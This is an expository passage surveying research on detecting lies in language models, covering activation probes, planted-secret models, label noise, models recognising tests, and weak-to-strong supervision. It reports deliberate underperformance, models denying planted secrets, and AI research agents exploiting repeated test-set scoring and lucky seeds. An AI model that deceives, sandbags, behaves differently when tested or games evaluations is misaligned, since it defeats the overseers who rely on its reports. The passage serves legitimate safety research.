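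Many of the detectors are probes. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment it processes. A linear probe is a logistic regression on these numbers, like the linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features. It takes little compute to run and might detect lies that can't be detected from the text alone.

### Lies told on instruction

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a well-known probe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes its training data as short factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or to deceive, with the instruction serving as the label. The data is "off-policy" because the model under study did not write the statements, whereas text it generates itself is "on-policy".

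Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set this threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

Narrow training data can make a probe fragile. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes distinguished lies from honest replies with an AUC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but did much worse when the data changed. Training on a variety of writing styles raised the AUC on unseen styles to about 0.98.

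*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which truth probes trained only on non-deceptive contexts had an AUC near zero in deceptive ones. They separated true from false almost perfectly, but classified each as the other. This is probably because the true answer in an honest context is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained only on such contexts could learn to detect either one, and they are opposites when the model lies. Probes trained on both kinds of context reached an AUC of 1.000.

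Broader training does not always produce a single probe that detects every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, more than the choice of training data or layer. Picking the best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while picking the best one for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but the latter required choosing the probes using the known labels.

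### Training on a model's own lies

Off-policy text was one suspected cause of these failures, since a probe might learn features that have nothing to do with how the model itself lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, therefore collected about 200,000 labelled examples, mostly on-policy, from eight families of models. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

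1. Ask a question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, for example by telling a model that it will be shut down if it plays chess too well.
3. Treat a contradiction between the two answers as a possible lie.
4. Have another model, GPT-5, check the label with full information about the set-up.

They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect lies in transcripts, using half of the lie types for training. The AUC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. On-policy data was therefore not enough to make these detectors generalise, though the result does not show how activation probes would have performed with the same data.

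Surface similarity predicted which detectors transferred. Training on denials of an ability in one task helped detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help detect lies told while playing a role.

The labels were uncertain too. GPT-5 changed about 25% of them, and 46% in a category where models favoured their own earlier statements. If a share $\rho$ of the labels in each class is wrong at random, even a perfect detector has a measured AUC of only $1-\rho$. The AUC of 0.95 therefore means that at most 5% of the labels can still be wrong at random. Any further errors must be predictable from the transcripts, and the detector has learned them along with the lies. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a human annotator, who also could not see the models' beliefs, on five to ten examples per category. The two agreed on 60% to 100% of them.

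Research on human lies has a similar problem. The meta-analysis *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) estimates that detectors are 5.7 percentage points more accurate in studies where nobody can verify the true labels. One possible reason is that assigning people to lie or tell the truth produces two unusually distinct groups.

### Why confirmed examples are scarce

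Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Most apparent cases have simpler explanations.

A model that gives a false answer may be acting on reflex. If it was fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may have no aim to change what Alice believes, just as an opossum can play dead without a theory about its predator. The model may also be roleplaying. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice,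 as if writing fiction.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But after the MASK prompts, asking it to stop roleplaying almost always got it to give its real identity. If Gemini comes to believe that it is Qwen, it is not lying when it says so.

All these explanations can fit the same transcript, so the true label cannot be identified from the transcript alone, just as accuracy cannot be identified from unlabelled data. Experiments can help. For example, a dog that whines at the door to be let out may be deceiving its owner or repeating what worked before, and an experiment can test whether it adapts when the owner looks sceptical. But biologists can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. A language model's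 goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and changing the prompt to test one may change the other.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether various prompts were likely to occur in real use. Larger and newer models generally rated most of the MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have caused some of this suspicion. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) warns that if models can tell evaluation from deployment, standard benchmarks may never elicit strategic deception.

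A detector can also learn to recognise when the model thinks it is being tested, rather than when it is lying. Suppose that all the staged lies look like tests to the model, but only 10% of the honest transcripts do. A probe that detects only whether the model thinks it is being tested is then right 95% of the time on a balanced dataset. If only 1% of transcripts in ordinary use look like tests, whether or not the model is lying, the probe catches 1% of the lies. Importance weighting can't correct this, because the staged data contain no lies that look like ordinary use.

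Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the shortage of confirmed cases, including detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, taking labels from a model's written reasoning, and planting a belief in a model by fine-tuning. They think these approaches are worth trying but have similar problems. A detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception, but nobody can test it without confirmed cases. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants suggested games such as Liar's Poker, where it is clear who is deceiving whom.

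### Models with a planted secret

Cooney and colleagues took up the idea of planting beliefs by fine-tuning 13 models to act on a secret and deny it when asked. Some treat the user as a woman but claim not to know the user's gender. To check that the belief was more than a memorised response, they gave these models indirect tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the planted belief 78% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B did so 60% of the time.

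The table compares three detectors on lies the model was prompted to tell and on lies about the planted secrets. The second detector reads the model's activations as it answers a question about whether it lied. The third checks for unusual patterns in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, planted | AUC, prompted | AUC, planted |
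|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Some of the loss comes from the threshold, which was chosen on ordinary chatbot replies and no longer separates planted lies from honest replies. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranks a planted lie above an honest reply 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is close to chance. Correcting the threshold would require labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

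A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning as well as the replies, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the planted secrets. The comparison favours this detector because Cooney and colleagues discarded examples whose reasoning did not clearly show what the tested model believed. They point out that proving a model holds a belief it denies is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method already detects.

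### Labels that follow from the transcript

In March 2026, the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI wrote in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that it was still an open question whether off-policy lie detectors were practical. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues were more optimistic that October in *Telling FIBS*. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, almost none of which came from the models they probed, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them.

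To address the labelling problem, they leave intentions aside and train on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. In many examples, a true or false answer is followed by the question "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is a falsehood after a false answer and honest after a true one, and the reverse holds for "No". The dataset contains all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word "Yes" or a false first answer. They use another language model's verdicts to estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but this method would miss any errors that the verdicts and the labels share.

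They then tested the probes on secrets that the transcript doesn't reveal, using seven of the planted-secret models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. This is a large improvement on the earlier AUC of 0.75, although the models and examples were not identical. In simulated tasks for AI agents, the best probes also did slightly better than monitors that read only the agents' actions.

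However, a simpler method detected the hidden goals about as well as the probe did. It asks the model whether it was truthful and compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". Its median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged, so the test again favours lies that can be detected in some other way.

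The failure on mathematics shows how hard such results are to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal. Consistent with this, the AUC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour. If they are right, the probe was working but was scored against a wrong label. But explaining a failure this way requires evidence about the model's belief that doesn't come from the probe, and Smith and colleagues consider such evidence scarce.

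When lies are rare, even a good detector can flag far more honest replies than lies. On the researchers' own model, which secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider, the probe caught 94% of lies and flagged 2% of honest denials. If one reply in 10,000 were a lie, a detector with these rates would flag more than 200 honest replies for every lie it caught.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Labels can also be wrong because the work is too difficult for the labeller to judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by letting a small language model play the part of the human. They trained the small model on true labels, used its predictions on new examples to train a much larger one, and measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

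$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on true labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Student models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the task most relevant to training AI assistants.

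The student's improvement over its supervisor is surprising. Burns and colleagues describe the supervisor's errors as instance-dependent, and like wrong pseudo-labels in self-training, these errors do not average out with more data. Given unlimited data, the student that best fits the supervisor's labels would copy the supervisor exactly and would not improve on it. But a pretrained student with limited data can learn the intended task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, much as networks fit correct labels before wrong ones.

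The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and a student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share its errors on at least 10% of the questions. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy on the preference task often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the peak would have added 15 percentage points to the recovered share, but finding the peak requires true labels. Using the weak labels to choose the stopping point captured only about a third of that gain.

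Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term had little effect or did harm when the two models were close in ability. Human errors may also be easier to copy than a small model's, because language models learn from human text and probably represent human misjudgements well.

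### Weak supervision since 2025

Later theory relates the student's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) studies the inequality

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}}\le\text{error}_{\text{supervisor}}-(\text{disagreement}-\epsilon).$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the disagreement is 0.10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.22. If $\epsilon$ is 0.15, the bound rises to 0.35, which doesn't guarantee any improvement over the supervisor. Disagreement is easy to measure without true labels, but it doesn't show on its own which model is right.

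More data does not always correct the errors caused by weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its model of the problem, training on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the target, even if the labels are refined first. Under further assumptions, another procedure converges to the target, but it is not yet practical for language models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training the student for too long, which matches the early peak in accuracy.

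*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported much higher recovery on a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents, working in parallel for five days, found a method that recovered 97%.

Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, explicitly models instance-dependent noise. It estimates the supervisor's error rates as a function of features such as the supervisor's confidence and combines them with the strong model's own opinion:

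$$P(y\mid\tilde y,x)\propto P(\tilde y\mid y,x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% probability of being the better one, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the products are $0.4\times0.7=0.28$ for A and $0.6\times0.3=0.18$ for B, so A remains more likely, at 61%. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, B becomes more likely, at 79%. The method then trains the student on these probabilities, re-estimates the error rates with the student's predictions and repeats, much like Dawid-Skene. It therefore depends on the strong model's initial predictions being informative.

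The agents had no direct access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score computed from those labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, and that agents sometimes selected lucky random seeds. Results elsewhere are a fairer test of the methods. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried the noise-modelling method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within noise. The model's preferences between replies, as the researchers had measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.
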